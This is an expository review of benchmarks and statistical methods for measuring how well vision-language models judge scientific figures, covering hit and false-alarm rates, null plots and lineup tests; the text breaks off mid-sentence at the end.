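*Towards Characterizing Scientific Image Utility and Upgradability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIU²A, a benchmark for judges that have only the figure and no text to compare it with. Li, Yan and colleagues used an image-editing model to change, remove, add or swap something in scientific images, including charts, diagrams and drawings of molecules. The judge has to decide whether an image contains an error and, if so, describe what and where it is.

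| Model | Detection accuracy | Description score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 82.5% | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 79.4% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3% | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.4% | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.1% | 6.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that description is the hard part and that detection is "largely solved," but their accuracy scores don't support the claim about detection. They found that Llama answered "yes" almost regardless of the image in a later step of the same benchmark, where models decide whether an error can be repaired. It probably did the same in the detection step, which would explain how it came second there while its descriptions were nearly worthless.

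The main results cover only the four kinds of alteration and don't report how often the models flag unaltered figures. Without that rate, we can't tell whether any of these models can detect errors. The prompt does warn that the figure "may or may not contain a deliberate visual error", but the "no error" labels seem to belong to altered images in which experts thought the error was undetectable. Each item also includes the original image, but only as a reference for judging repairs. The detection accuracy of 82.5% is therefore not evidence of a low false-alarm rate.

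GPT-5.4's low score may be a result of flagging errors less readily. If most of the labels are "error", as Llama's score suggests, a model that flags few errors will score poorly. GPT-5.4 might be the better judge on a collection where most figures are sound.

The description scores are more informative, because a model can't earn them by always answering "yes". Removed elements were the hardest to describe. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 14.3 on them and 24.9 on added elements, probably because an added line is visible in the figure, whereas a missing scale bar has to be inferred from what the figure should contain. A rubric can help by listing the elements that a figure must have.

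### Being deceived and detecting deception

A figure can also mislead when every number in it is correct. *Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) includes a chart of enrolment under the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law. Its vertical axis is inverted, so rising enrolment looks like a fall. Another chart starts its axis at 36%, which exaggerates the gap between two answers in a poll about Brexit.

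When an inverted axis makes rising enrolment look like a decline, a model can report the trend correctly without detecting the misleading design. It may read the tick labels carefully and report a rise, but never mention that the axis is upside down. Another model may point out the inverted axis and still describe enrolment as falling. Asking "Did enrolment rise?" tests only whether the model is deceived, while asking "Is this chart misleading?" tests only whether it detects the problem.

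A plot judge needs to read misleading charts correctly and to detect that they are misleading. If a chart deceives the judge, the judge may approve a false sentence in the text. If the judge reads the chart correctly but doesn't detect the misleading design, it will pass a figure that deceives human readers. According to Tonglet and colleagues, earlier studies found that misleading charts easily deceive both people and VLMs when they answer questions about the data. Their own benchmark, Misviz, measures detection of misleading charts.

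### How often models flag sound charts

Misviz has 2,604 real charts from the web. The misleading ones have at least one of 12 flaws, such as a truncated or inverted axis, uneven tick intervals, 3D effects, or bars whose sizes don't match their labels. The model is given definitions of all 12 flaws and has to identify which ones, if any, are present. The test set has 1,441 misleading charts and 636 sound ones. Tonglet and colleagues report precision and hit rate, which are enough, with these counts, to calculate the false-alarm rate.

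| Model | Misleading charts flagged | Sound charts flagged | Precision | Exact set of flaws named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "misleading" | 100% | 100% | 69% | n/a |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 39% | 85% | 54% |
| o3 | 90% | 32% | 87% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87% | 60% | 77% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 96% | 77% | 74% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34% | 39% | 66% | 5% |

GPT-4.1 and o3 have high precision mainly because most of the charts are misleading. They flagged about a third of the sound charts. If only 2% of charts were misleading, about 5% of their flags would be correct. The smallest Qwen model flagged sound charts more often than misleading ones, so a chart it flagged was less likely to be misleading than one it didn't flag.

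The last column applies to misleading charts and is closer to a proper hit rate, because it requires the model to name the right flaws. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had the highest hit rate in the table, but it named the correct set of flaws on only 5% of the misleading charts. It was in effect calling nearly everything misleading. Even GPT-4.1's hit rate falls from 94% to 54% when it has to name exactly the right flaws. This requirement is a bit harsh, since some charts have several flaws and some categories overlap.

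The false-alarm rates could be too high or too low. The sound charts came from an online forum for attractive charts, and annotators confirmed that they had none of the 12 flaws. But the annotators had been reminded that most of the charts were not misleading, which may have made them lenient, so some of the models' false alarms could be real flaws. Many of the misleading charts, meanwhile, came from forums that collect ugly ones. A model could partly tell the groups apart by their style, and it would lose that advantage on ordinary scientific plots.

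All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may flag fewer sound charts.

### Longer checklists and fixed rules

Giving a model a longer checklist of flaws can make it worse at detecting them. Lo and Qu, in a 2025 study cited by Tonglet and colleagues, tested four models with different prompts on 150 charts and found that detection accuracy fell as the prompt listed more types of flaw. Das and Mueller reported high accuracy in 2026 with their own prompt, so a long list can still work. But only 16% of the charts in Lo and Qu's dataset and 20% in Das and Mueller's were sound, so a model could score high accuracy on either dataset while still raising many false alarms.

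A model given a checklist can misapply it. Tonglet and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4.1's errors on Misviz and attributed 14 to misapplied definitions. For example, the model flagged a "dual axis" on charts that had several lines but only one vertical axis. It also flagged pie charts because their slices didn't add up to 100, although the labels were counts, not percentages. Another 10 errors came from misjudging the sizes of bars or slices.

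Some checklist items are much more reliable than others. Tonglet and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-72B label a separate collection of web charts, then checked ten charts for each label. The model was right about all ten charts it labeled "3D" and nine of the ten it labeled as having uneven tick intervals, but only two of the ten for truncated axes and none of the ten for misuse of a line chart. Ten charts per flaw is a small sample, but users who ran the same check on their own judge could drop the least reliable items and miss few real flaws as a result.

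Many axis problems can be found without a VLM if the script that made the plot is available. Tonglet and colleagues wrote a program that applies fixed rules to the positions and labels of the tick marks. They tested it on synthetic charts, for which they had the exact axis data.

| Method, on synthetic charts | Misleading charts flagged | Sound charts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules with exact axis data | 52% | about 0.3% | 99.7% |
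| GPT-4.1 with the image | 77% | about 51% | 73% |

The rules cover only six of the 12 flaws, so they miss a lot, but they almost never flag a sound chart. If 2% of charts were flawed, nearly 80% of the rules' flags would be correct, compared with about 3% of GPT-4.1's. The advantage disappears if the program has to extract the axis data from the image of an unfamiliar chart. On the real charts in Misviz, its hit rate fell to 20% and its precision to 63%.

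The rules would also need changes to work on scientific plots. They treat any vertical axis that starts above zero as truncated, which makes sense for bar charts but would wrongly flag many good line plots. Tonglet and colleagues include a chart of global temperature whose axis covers such a wide range that the warming looks flat. A logarithmic axis with evenly spaced ticks at 1, 10 and 100 would break the rule about tick intervals. Many plots of stellar brightness would break the rule about inverted axes, because astronomers' magnitudes get smaller as stars get brighter and the axis usually runs backwards. A VLM with the same definitions in its prompt could make the same mistakes unless the prompt also lists the field's conventions.

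## Scoring figures and ranking results

A plot judge can be asked to answer yes/no questions about a figure, such as whether the legend names every curve, to score the figure, or to pick the best of several results. Its agreement with people depends heavily on the task. People also agree with one another more on some questions than on others, so a judge's agreement rate means little unless we also know how often people agree with one another and how often a judge could match them without seeing the figure.

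### Yes/no questions about a chart

*DeepChart* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests models that read long documents, such as company filings, and turn the numbers into charts. For each task, Gemini 3 Pro looked at a correct reference chart and wrote a rubric of yes/no questions whose answers for that chart are all "yes". The questions cover whether a chart follows the request, shows the intended trends and orderings, and is readable. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-Flash, then answered them for each generated chart.

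To check this judge, people answered the same questions for 180 charts, chosen to include good, middling and bad ones. Two annotators answered each question separately, and a third settled disagreements. The judge matched the human answer on 94.1% of 2,339 questions, with a kappa of 0.85.

Those two numbers imply that one answer, probably "yes", was correct for about 72% of the questions. A judge that always gave that answer would have scored about 72%, well below the 94.1% this judge scored. If its errors were split evenly between false passes and false failures, it passed about 11% of the items that people failed and failed about 4% of the items that people passed. At that 4% rate, about 40% of sound charts would fail at least one of their roughly 13 questions, if the errors were independent.

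The result also applies to only one judge, Qwen3-VL-Flash. Tang and colleagues gave the same questions to GPT-5.2, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3.5-Plus, which agreed with Qwen3-VL-Flash on only 77% to 82% of them. Since Qwen3-VL-Flash differed from people on just 6%, GPT-5.2 must have differed from people on at least 17%. Someone who used the same rubric with a more powerful model could easily get worse agreement with people.

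The questions were also fairly easy. Gemini wrote the questions about the data under instructions to avoid exact values and ask about things like which bar is taller. A chart with the wrong numbers can pass such questions. On market reports, the models' charts passed 45% of the visual questions on average, but the values the models had calculated for those charts had an average F1 of only 0.28.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) reports a similar result with a rubric that does check the data. Experts wrote pass/fail criteria for 24 charting tasks, including whether the plotted values match the spreadsheet. A majority vote of VLM judges agreed with 94.5% of human verdicts on charts made by Claude Opus 4.6.

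### Scores from 1 to 10

Raters find it harder to agree on a score, because they have to decide how much each flaw matters. *SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected scores for 1,200 figures from computer-science papers. At least three trained annotators scored each figure from 1 to 10 on clarity, layout, consistency with the caption, consistency with the text and risk of misleading the reader. The overall score is the average of these scores.

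The best of 29 combinations of model and method used three calls to GPT-5.6 Sol. One received the image, another received only the caption and text, and the third compared the reports from the first two. This combination's overall score was within one point of the human average on 93.4% of the figures.

This result is much weaker evidence than DeepChart's 94.1%, though it looks about as good. Most published figures are decent, so the human averages cluster around 8. A program that gave every figure 8.13 would be within one point of the human average on 87.9% of them, and six of the 29 combinations did worse than that. The best judge's average error was 0.42 points, compared with 0.57 for always guessing 8.13.

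Spearman's correlation is more informative here because it measures how similarly two raters order the same figures, and the constant guess can't order them at all. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The best judge's correlation with the human averages was 0.60, so it could tell better figures from worse ones, but not very precisely.

Two human raters were within one point of each other on only 71.5% of figures. This doesn't mean that the judge was better than a person, because it was compared with an average of several raters, which is less erratic than any one rater's scores. For example, raters gave one figure 10, 9 and 6 for consistency with the caption, an average of 8.33. A score of 8 would be within one point of that average, but within one point of only one rater's score.

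People disagreed most about captions, with two raters' scores falling within one point of each other just 52.5% of the time. Much of the disagreement was about how much a caption should include. Caption scores differed by at least three points on 649 figures, and for 435 of these the raters' comments mentioned omissions but no mismatch between caption and figure. A yes/no question such as "Does the caption name the groups being compared?" would avoid some of this disagreement, because raters wouldn't have to decide how many points to deduct for an omission.

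The best judge also depends on what the scores are for. When asked for all the scores in a single request, GPT-5.6 Sol was within one point on 92.0% of figures and Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro on 83.2%, which is below the constant guess. Both had a correlation of about 0.57 with the human averages, so they would be about equally good at finding the worst figures in a batch. But a fixed rule such as "reject anything below 7" would work badly with Doubao unless someone first adjusted its scale.

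An overall score can also hide the kind of defect that a plot judge should catch. If a figure gets 9 on four criteria but 3 on the fifth because its caption describes a bar that isn't there, its average is 7.8, which looks normal for this collection. The scores for separate criteria are therefore more useful than their average.

Separating the image from the text reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's average error only slightly, from 0.448 to 0.418, and required three calls per figure. Deng and colleagues don't claim that the difference is statistically significant. In a follow-up on 120 figures, they ran the three-step method with extended reasoning turned off and without the text-recognition software used in the main test. GPT-5.6 Sol's average error was then 0.746, higher than that of the constant guess on the full set. The figures were different, but a gap this large suggests that a validated judge needs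 checking again when its settings change.

### Ratings with a reference plot

Scoring is easier with a correct plot to compare against. In *AstroVisBench*, Joseph, Husain and colleagues (2025) had language models write code for astronomical plots. Five professional astronomers then rated the results as having no error, a minor error or a major error. They saw the request, the generated plot, a reference plot and the code for both plots. VLM judges did the same task.

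On 30 tasks that all five astronomers rated, the best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a correlation of 0.82 with their average rating. The astronomers' individual ratings had a correlation of only 0.69 with one another, but the judge again had the advantage of being compared with an average. A sixth astronomer who agreed with each of the five about as well as they agreed with one another would have a correlation of roughly 0.80 with their average. The judge therefore did about as well as one more astronomer would, which is still a good result for a model from 2024.

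The result may not apply to a judge that has no reference plot, such as the one in cmbagent. Correlation also doesn't measure how strict a judge is. A judge that reported a minor error in every sound plot and a major error in every faulty one could correlate well with the experts while flagging every plot.

The astronomers also compared pairs of plots that they had put in the same error category and said which they preferred. They agreed less on these preferences (kappa 0.44) than on the error categories (0.53). Joseph and colleagues attribute this to differences in background and taste. No judge can match all the experts if they disagree about which of two acceptable plots is better.

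### Choosing the best result

*VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether VLMs can pick the best of several results on a stated criterion. It uses comparison figures from computer-vision papers, which show the outputs of competing methods side by side. Most of these outputs are images such as depth maps, 3D surfaces and edited photographs, so the test doesn't involve reading axes, but the task is close to choosing among several fits to the same data.

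Each of the 309 questions shows two to four outputs, labelled only with letters, and asks which is best on a criterion such as sharpness or completeness. The correct answer is the output described as best in the paper.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the 21 judges, at 68.6%. Guessing would give 32.2%, and picking the output that an automatic image-quality model scored highest gave at most 41.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58%, and all three models now have successors.

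The judges used the images. When Vu and colleagues replaced the outputs with blank tiles, the accuracy of the six judges they tested this way fell to about chance. Recognising the published figures probably didn't help the judges much, because mirroring every output barely changed Gemini's accuracy.

The judges used the criterion much less. The table shows their scores when the question was just "Which output is better overall?" and how often each judge chose the same output regardless of the order of the options. These are new runs, so the scores differ slightly from those above.

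| Judge | Correct, criterion named | Correct, "better overall" | Same choice in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 61.2% | 52.4% | 51.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 58.6% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.0% | 51.8% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 53.7% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 45.6% | 39.5% | 20.4% |

The judges kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy when the criterion was removed. They may mostly pick the output that looks best and pay little attention to the question. But the output that is best on the criterion may often be best overall too, in which case even a judge that followed the criterion carefully would lose little accuracy without it. VisionQ can't separate these explanations because it has no cases where the right answer changes with the question, such as when one output is sharper and another is more complete.

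The best-looking curve among several fits may not be the best model. When cmbagent's judge chose among fitted models, it had a numerical measure of fit as well as the plots.

For 205 questions, the original figure included a reference image, such as the input photograph or the true shape. Adding it raised the scores of the five larger judges by 5 to 10 percentage points, although MiMo's gain could be due to chance. The smallest judge's score fell by 9 points, perhaps because it handled the extra images poorly.

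### Why the authors' claims are an imperfect standard

Authors know their data well, and their published claims provide answers for thousands of comparisons. But they also want their method to win, and they choose which examples to print. In every VisionQ question, the "correct" answer is the paper's own method or a variant of it, so a judge that generally tends to favor newer or more polished outputs could score well without assessing the criterion.

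Vu and colleagues therefore had two people with computer-vision experience answer 126 of the questions without knowing which method had produced each output. On the 88 questions where both chose an output, one agreed with the authors 62.5% of the time and the other 68.2%. The two chose the same output on 62 questions, but on 15 of those, about a quarter, their shared choice differed from the authors'.

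Some of these cases may be the fault of the question rather than the authors. The small crops may leave out the relevant detail, or the criterion may need a reference image. One rater answered "cannot tell" on 30% of the questions.

The judges' clearest errors are on the 47 questions where both raters agreed with the authors. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a different output on nine of them, or about one in five. With so few questions, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 33%. On the 60 questions where at least one rater disagreed with the authors, Gemini disagreed with the authors 40% of the time.

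Over all 126 questions, Gemini agreed with the authors 71.4% of the time, more than either rater did. This does not show that Gemini is the better reader, because the raters could decline to answer and Gemini's answers may simply match the authors' taste.

Agreement among judges doesn't establish which answer is correct either. On ten questions, none of the 21 judges chose the authors' winner, and typically 17 of them chose the same alternative. Six of these questions were in the human study, and on four of them at least one rater agreed with the judges. The authors' claims may be wrong there, or people and models may be making the same mistake.

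### How the order of options changes the choice

Gemini's accuracy was 70.9% with the options in their original order and 69.2% averaged over all the orders tested. But Gemini chose the same output in every order on only 64.7% of the questions. Accuracy changed little because the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled out.

On one question about 3D reconstruction, MiMo v2.5 chose one method in two of the four orders, another method in the third, and the authors' method in the fourth. Someone who asked only once would have received a definite answer with no sign that it was arbitrary.

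Some judges also favour the last option. On the 309 questions, Gemini, MiMo and GPT-5.3-codex chose it 36% to 39% of the time, compared with the 30% expected from random guessing. The bias was much stronger on a larger set of questions whose prompts also included the figure's caption. On that set, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-codex chose the last option about 54% of the time, though it was correct only 39% of the time. The captions may have caused the stronger bias, but the questions were also different.

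Taking a vote over the different orders lowered the scores of five of the six judges, partly because Vu and colleagues counted ties as wrong. Averaging the probabilities that the model gave to each output across the orders worked better. It raised the small Gemma model's score on the larger set from 47.0% to 56.7%, but required nearly three times as many calls. Training the same model on every order of the options similarly raised its score from 50.4% to 61.0%, with a single call.

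Many commercial services don't provide these probabilities. A user can still repeat the question with the options in different orders and treat a changing answer as "no clear winner", which is often correct when the results are close.

### Invented omissions and missed fabrications

Oamen and colleagues checked what kinds of error GPT-4o finds when it grades descriptions of figures in SciFigBench against an expert description and a checklist. People also graded 120 of these descriptions, written by four models about 30 figures. The hit rates and false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published counts, taking the human grades as correct.

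| Error in the description | Flagged by people | Flagged by the judge | Flagged by both | Judge's hit rate | Judge's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 55 | 80 | 47 | 85% | 51% |
| Wrong colour, marker or other visual attribute | 68 | 78 | 51 | 75% | 52% |
| Missing visual feature | 11 | 110 | 11 | 100% | 91% |
| Missing purpose of the chart | 1 | 79 | 1 | 100% | 66% |
| Fabricated content | 30 | 3 | 2 | 7% | 1% |

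The judge flagged missing features in 110 of the 120 descriptions, while people flagged them in 11. It seems to have treated every item on the checklist as required in every description. But it caught only two of 30 cases of fabricated content. Oamen and colleagues explain that it accepted plausible inventions as valid.

They also conclude that the judge reliably detects errors tied to visible evidence, such as wrong numbers. The judge's hit rates support this, but it also reported a wrong number in about half of the descriptions where people found none.

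A judge that penalizes omissions but tends to miss invented details rewards a model for including too much in its description. The checklist for a line plot has 15 items, and a description that omits a major one loses 6.7 points out of 100. When a model cannot determine whether the plot has a feature on the checklist, leaving it out will probably lose those points, while the judge will probably miss an invented detail.

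*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* describes how VLM judges favour the more informative answer even when it conflicts with the image. A judge choosing between two explanations of a plot may likewise favour the longer, more specific one because of details that the plot doesn't show. It is safer to break each explanation into separate claims and ask the judge whether the plot supports each one.

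The audit doesn't cast the same doubt on the blurred-label results from SciFigBench, because there GPT-4o only had to check what each answer said about one known label.

### Right on average, wrong on single figures

For whole models, GPT-4o's grades had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the human grades. There were only four models, so this means GPT-4o ranked them in the same order as the human grades did, except that it swapped two adjacent models. For single descriptions, the correlation was 0.58.

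A judge can do better on averages than on single cases. In a made-up example, two models, A and B, each describe five figures, and both people and the judge score the descriptions out of 100.

| Figure | People: A | People: B | Judge: A | Judge: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| 2 | 85 | 75 | 90 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 90 | 85 | 70 |
| 4 | 95 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| 5 | 75 | 85 | 80 | 65 |
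| Average | 85 | 80 | 80 | 70 |

The judge correctly ranks A above B on average. The judge and people each rank A higher on three of the five figures, but their rankings match only on figure 2.

Averaging a judge's scores over more figures makes the ranking of models more reliable, but it doesn't improve the individual verdicts. Suppose model A is truly 5 points better than model B on every figure, and the judge's score for each description has a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. On any one figure, the judge will score A higher only 59% of the time. Averaged over 250 figures, it will rank A first more than 99.9% of the time. A benchmark can therefore use this judge to compare models, but for a scientist checking one plot, it would be only slightly better than chance.

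Averaging removes only random errors. GPT-4o's scores were also too low by different amounts for different models, about 9 points for Gemma 3 27B and 26 points for GPT-5.2. If one model was truly 5 points better than another, but the judge underscored it by 16 points more, the worse model would come out 11 points ahead, however many figures the judge graded.

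## Measuring the judge on one's own plots

A judge's error rates depend on the model, the prompt and the plots, so published rates are only a rough guide to how it will do in a particular laboratory. A laboratory that makes its plots with a script can measure the rates itself. The same script can draw sound plots and plots with a deliberate defect, so the right answers are certain. The steps are:

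1. Write down what counts as an anomaly, including the smallest one that matters.
2. Generate null plots.
3. Plant anomalies of several sizes in other plots.
4. Fix the prompt, the model and the plotting style.
5. Run the judge on all the plots in random order, each in a new session.
6. Count hits and false alarms separately.
7. Decide what will happen to a flagged plot.
8. Repeat the test when the model or the plotting style changes.

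### Deciding what counts as an anomaly

What counts as an anomaly can greatly change a judge's hit rate. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) collected 7,974 human judgments of residual plots, most from regression models that were wrong in a known way. In the main comparison, a standard statistical test detected 69% of the models that had left out a curve, while panels of people detected 32%. When the fault was instead that the size of the random errors varied, the test detected 76% and people 56%.

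Li and colleagues see the tests' greater sensitivity as a drawback, because many of the small departures would not affect an analysis. On their logarithmic scale of departure size, the test began to reject curved plots at about 2, while people began to reject them at about 3.25. They suggest the curve becomes a problem at around 3 to 3.5. A physicist looking for a faint new signal might still prefer the test. A judge that passes plots with small departures will have a low hit rate if those departures count as anomalies, as they would for the physicist, and a much higher one by Li and colleagues' standard.

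The definition should therefore include a minimum size, preferably tied to the result that matters. For example, a laboratory that fits thousands of spectral lines to measure their widths could define an anomaly as any feature that changes the fitted width by at least 5%. Complaints about fonts or missing labels can go on a separate list, so they count as neither hits nor false alarms.

### Making null plots

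In *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (2009), Buja, Cook and colleagues describe several ways to make null plots. For a scatter plot of housing costs against climate in American cities, they shuffle the housing costs among the cities, which keeps the values but breaks any link between the two variables. To test a fitted model, they simulate new data from it. The laboratory in the example can add random noise of the measured size to each fitted line, fit the result again and plot it with the usual script.

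Realistic null plots are hard to make, and *Trust Your Gut* (2024) gives this as a reason such methods can be difficult to use in practice. If the noise in real spectra is correlated between neighbouring points but the simulated noise is not, the null plots will look cleaner than real plots without anomalies, and the measured false-alarm rate will probably be too low. Copying noise from parts of the real spectra that contain no line would help.

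Buja and colleagues call their procedure for counting false discoveries "the Rorschach", after the inkblot test. A viewer looks at a series of null plots and reports any structure, all of which must be spurious. This measures false alarms of every kind, because nobody has to list in advance what the viewer might report. The reports also show which patterns the viewer most often invents. If a VLM keeps flagging the last few points of the spectrum, a sentence in the rubric telling it not to might help.

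Buja and colleagues also recommend leaving the viewer unsure whether the real plot is in the series, because someone who knows that every plot is null may become complacent. For a VLM, this means using the same prompt as in normal operation and neutral file names, since a name like "null_017.png" would reveal that the plot is null.

### Planting anomalies of several sizes

Posit (2026), a data analysis software company, planted realistic defects in a test called bluffbench2. The defects include stuck sensors, swapped columns, mixed units and missing values filled in along a fitted line. Models plot the data during an ordinary-looking analysis session. They get a full point for mentioning the defect unprompted and half a point for mentioning it only when asked what they see.

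The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%. But when Posit made the defects slightly more conspicuous, models tended to catch them consistently. A tester who plants anomalies of only one size could therefore get almost any hit rate, depending on the size chosen. Posit doesn't give a false-alarm rate, so we can't tell from its results whether a model that catches more defects also invents more.

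Here is a made-up result for the laboratory's spectral lines, with 25 planted anomalies of each size:

| Change in the fitted width | Anomalies caught | Hit rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25 of 25 | 100% (87% to 100%) |
| 20% | 25 of 25 | 100% (87% to 100%) |
| 10% | 20 of 25 | 80% (61% to 91%) |
| 5% | 10 of 25 | 40% (23% to 59%) |
| All sizes | 80 of 100 | 80% (71% to 87%) |

The overall hit rate of 80% applies only if real anomalies come in the same mix of sizes as the planted ones. If most real anomalies are near the 5% minimum, the judge will miss more than half of them. A flag should count as a hit only if it identifies the planted anomaly.

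### Fixing the prompt and the plotting style

A laboratory will usually try several prompts before choosing one. The prompt that does best on one set of plots has probably benefited from some luck there, so the final test of the chosen prompt needs plots that nobody has used for tuning.

The laboratory is also testing its plotting style. In bluffbench2, models sometimes added a fitted line to a plot without being asked, and they were then much less likely to notice the defect. The same could happen in systems like cmbagent, which adds theoretical curves to help its judge. But the models chose when to add a line, so the plots with lines may have been harder for other reasons. A laboratory could find out whether the line affects its own judge by drawing the same data with and without it.

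### Counting errors and their uncertainty

Suppose the judge flags 12 of 200 null plots and catches 80 of 100 planted anomalies. Its measured false-alarm rate is 6% and its hit rate is 80%. Another set of plots would give slightly different numbers, so each rate needs an interval. The Wilson interval is a good choice because it works even when a rate is close to 0 or 1:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

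Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of plots and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. That interval is 3.5% to 10.2% for the false-alarm rate and 71% to 87% for the hit rate.

If 2% of the laboratory's plots are anomalous, the measured rates give a precision of about 21%. Uncertainty in the false-alarm rate alone could put the precision anywhere from 14% to 32%, while uncertainty in the hit rate would only move it between about 19% and 23%. It therefore makes sense to use more null plots than planted anomalies. With 2,000 null plots and the same 6% false-alarm rate, the range of 14% to 32% would shrink to 19% to 24%.

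Running the judge five times on each of 200 null plots would produce 1,000 verdicts but still cover only those 200 plots, so it does not replace making more null plots.

A judge that raises no false alarms in the test can still raise them later. If it flags none of n null plots, the "rule of three" says that its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is the rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

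(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

Even with no false alarms on 200 null plots, the true false-alarm rate could be 1.5%. At that rate, with a hit rate of 80%, only about half of the flags would be real. To be confident that 90% of the flags were real, the laboratory would need about 1,650 null plots with no false alarms.

### Hiding the real plot in a lineup

Null plots can also help a viewer judge one real plot. In Buja and colleagues' lineup protocol, a script puts the real plot at a random position among 19 null plots. A viewer who has never seen the real plot picks the one that looks most different. If the real data contain no anomaly, the real plot is like the other 19, so the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. A correct pick is therefore evidence of an anomaly at the usual 5% significance level.

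Li and colleagues also let people answer that no plot stood out, and counted that answer as choosing all 20 plots equally. They recommend removing or simplifying axis labels and legends because these could bias the viewer.

Labels can bias VLMs. In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, Altman and Couch (2026) gave three models plots with generic labels, and the models described 85% to 100% of them correctly. But when Altman and Couch secretly altered a well-known dataset so that larger diamonds cost less, none of the models ever reported the falling trend.

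As Altman and Couch point out, a model can't ignore labels in a normal analysis, because it needs them to understand the data. In a lineup, the null plots can provide some of the context that labels normally would. If the null plots come from the standard theory of the cosmic microwave background and all 20 plots share the same axes, a spectrum with misplaced peaks will stand out even without labels.

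Several viewers can provide stronger evidence than one. If 3 of 10 independent viewers pick the real plot, the chance that at least that many would pick it by luck is about 1.2%. But viewers' answers are dependent when everyone sees the same lineup (see the documentation of *vinference*, a software package for lineup experiments). In *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues give a calculation that allows for some plots attracting more attention than others.

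### Why ten runs are not ten viewers

Buja and colleagues say that an analyst can take the lineup test on their own data only once, because they might recognise the real plot the second time. A VLM in a new session has no record of the plot, but it will tend to pick the same plot for the same reason because it is the same model.

Suppose a model always picks the same plot from a given lineup. If the data are sound, the chance that it has picked the real plot is 1 in 20, whether it runs once or ten times. Ten independent viewers would all pick the real plot by luck only about once in 10 trillion lineups, so someone who treated ten runs as ten viewers would be far too confident in the result.

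Using new null plots for each run doesn't fully solve this, because the real plot stays the same. If it has an odd-looking cluster by chance, that cluster may stand out in every run. A larger lineup is a better way to strengthen the evidence from one model. With 99 null plots, the chance of a lucky pick falls to 1%.

Larger lineups are also needed when anomalies are rare. If 2% of plots are anomalous and the viewer finds 80% of the anomalies, about a quarter of the picks from 20-plot lineups will be real anomalies. For half to be real, each lineup would need more than 60 plots.

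No one seems to have published a test of a general-purpose VLM on lineups, so it isn't clear how well one would do. Resolution could be a problem, because if Claude received 20 plots in a single image of 2,576 by 1,449 pixels, each would get only about 515 by 362 pixels. Sending the plots as separate images would avoid this but cost more. If the model tended to pick the last plot, that would not cause extra false alarms, because the real plot's position is random, but it could make the model miss real anomalies.

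### Scoring plots with autovi

Li, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Automated residual plot assessment with the R package autovi*, describe a tool that automates a similar comparison. autovi uses a small neural network trained only on residual plots, not a VLM. The network gives each plot a "visual signal strength", which estimates how far the residuals are from those of a correct model:

D = log(1 + K)

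K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. A correct model has a true D of 0. In their earlier paper on the network, Li and colleagues trained it on 80,000 simulated plots for which they could compute or approximate D. The best version used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so detecting broad patterns in residuals doesn't require much detail. They tried training a network on whole lineups, but it performed poorly.

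Even a sound plot usually scores above 0, because random noise contains some pattern. autovi therefore scores the real plot and, by default, 100 null plots, then calculates:

p = (1 + number of null plots scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of null plots)

One example fits a straight line to cars' stopping distances at different speeds. The real plot scored 3.16, and the null plots averaged 1.27. Three null plots scored at least as high as the real one, giving a p-value of 4/101, or about 0.04. autovi also refits the model to 100 resampled versions of the data to see how much the score varies.

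This comparison correctly accepts the triangular residual plot that the standard test wrongly rejected. The null plots use the same skewed predictors, so many of them are triangular too, and the real plot's score is unremarkable. The network also flagged residuals in the shape of a dinosaur, which standard tests for curvature and uneven spread missed.

Li and colleagues compared the network's decisions with those of people and standard tests on plots from the human experiment:

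| Departure | Agreement with the standard test | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven spread | 86% | 68% |
| Missing curve | 80% | 67% |

The network was less sensitive than the tests but more sensitive than people. Whether it is better than either depends on how small an anomaly is worth catching. In this comparison, the network rejected a plot only if that plot scored higher than all 19 null plots, which limits false alarms to about 5%.

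The network works only on residual plots drawn in autovi's own style. Li and colleagues extend it to another type of regression and give one successful example, but warn that it may fail if problem-free plots from the new model don't look like those from linear regression.

A laboratory could use a VLM's scores in the same way, but many VLMs repeat the same few scores. If a VLM gives 0.85 to the real plot and to 6 of 100 null plots, p is 7/101, or about 0.07. Because of these ties, p would be no lower even if the real plot had the largest anomaly in the collection.

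### Adding a second test

Suppose the laboratory adds a numerical test with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If its errors are independent of the judge's, 1,000 plots with a 2% base rate will divide as follows:

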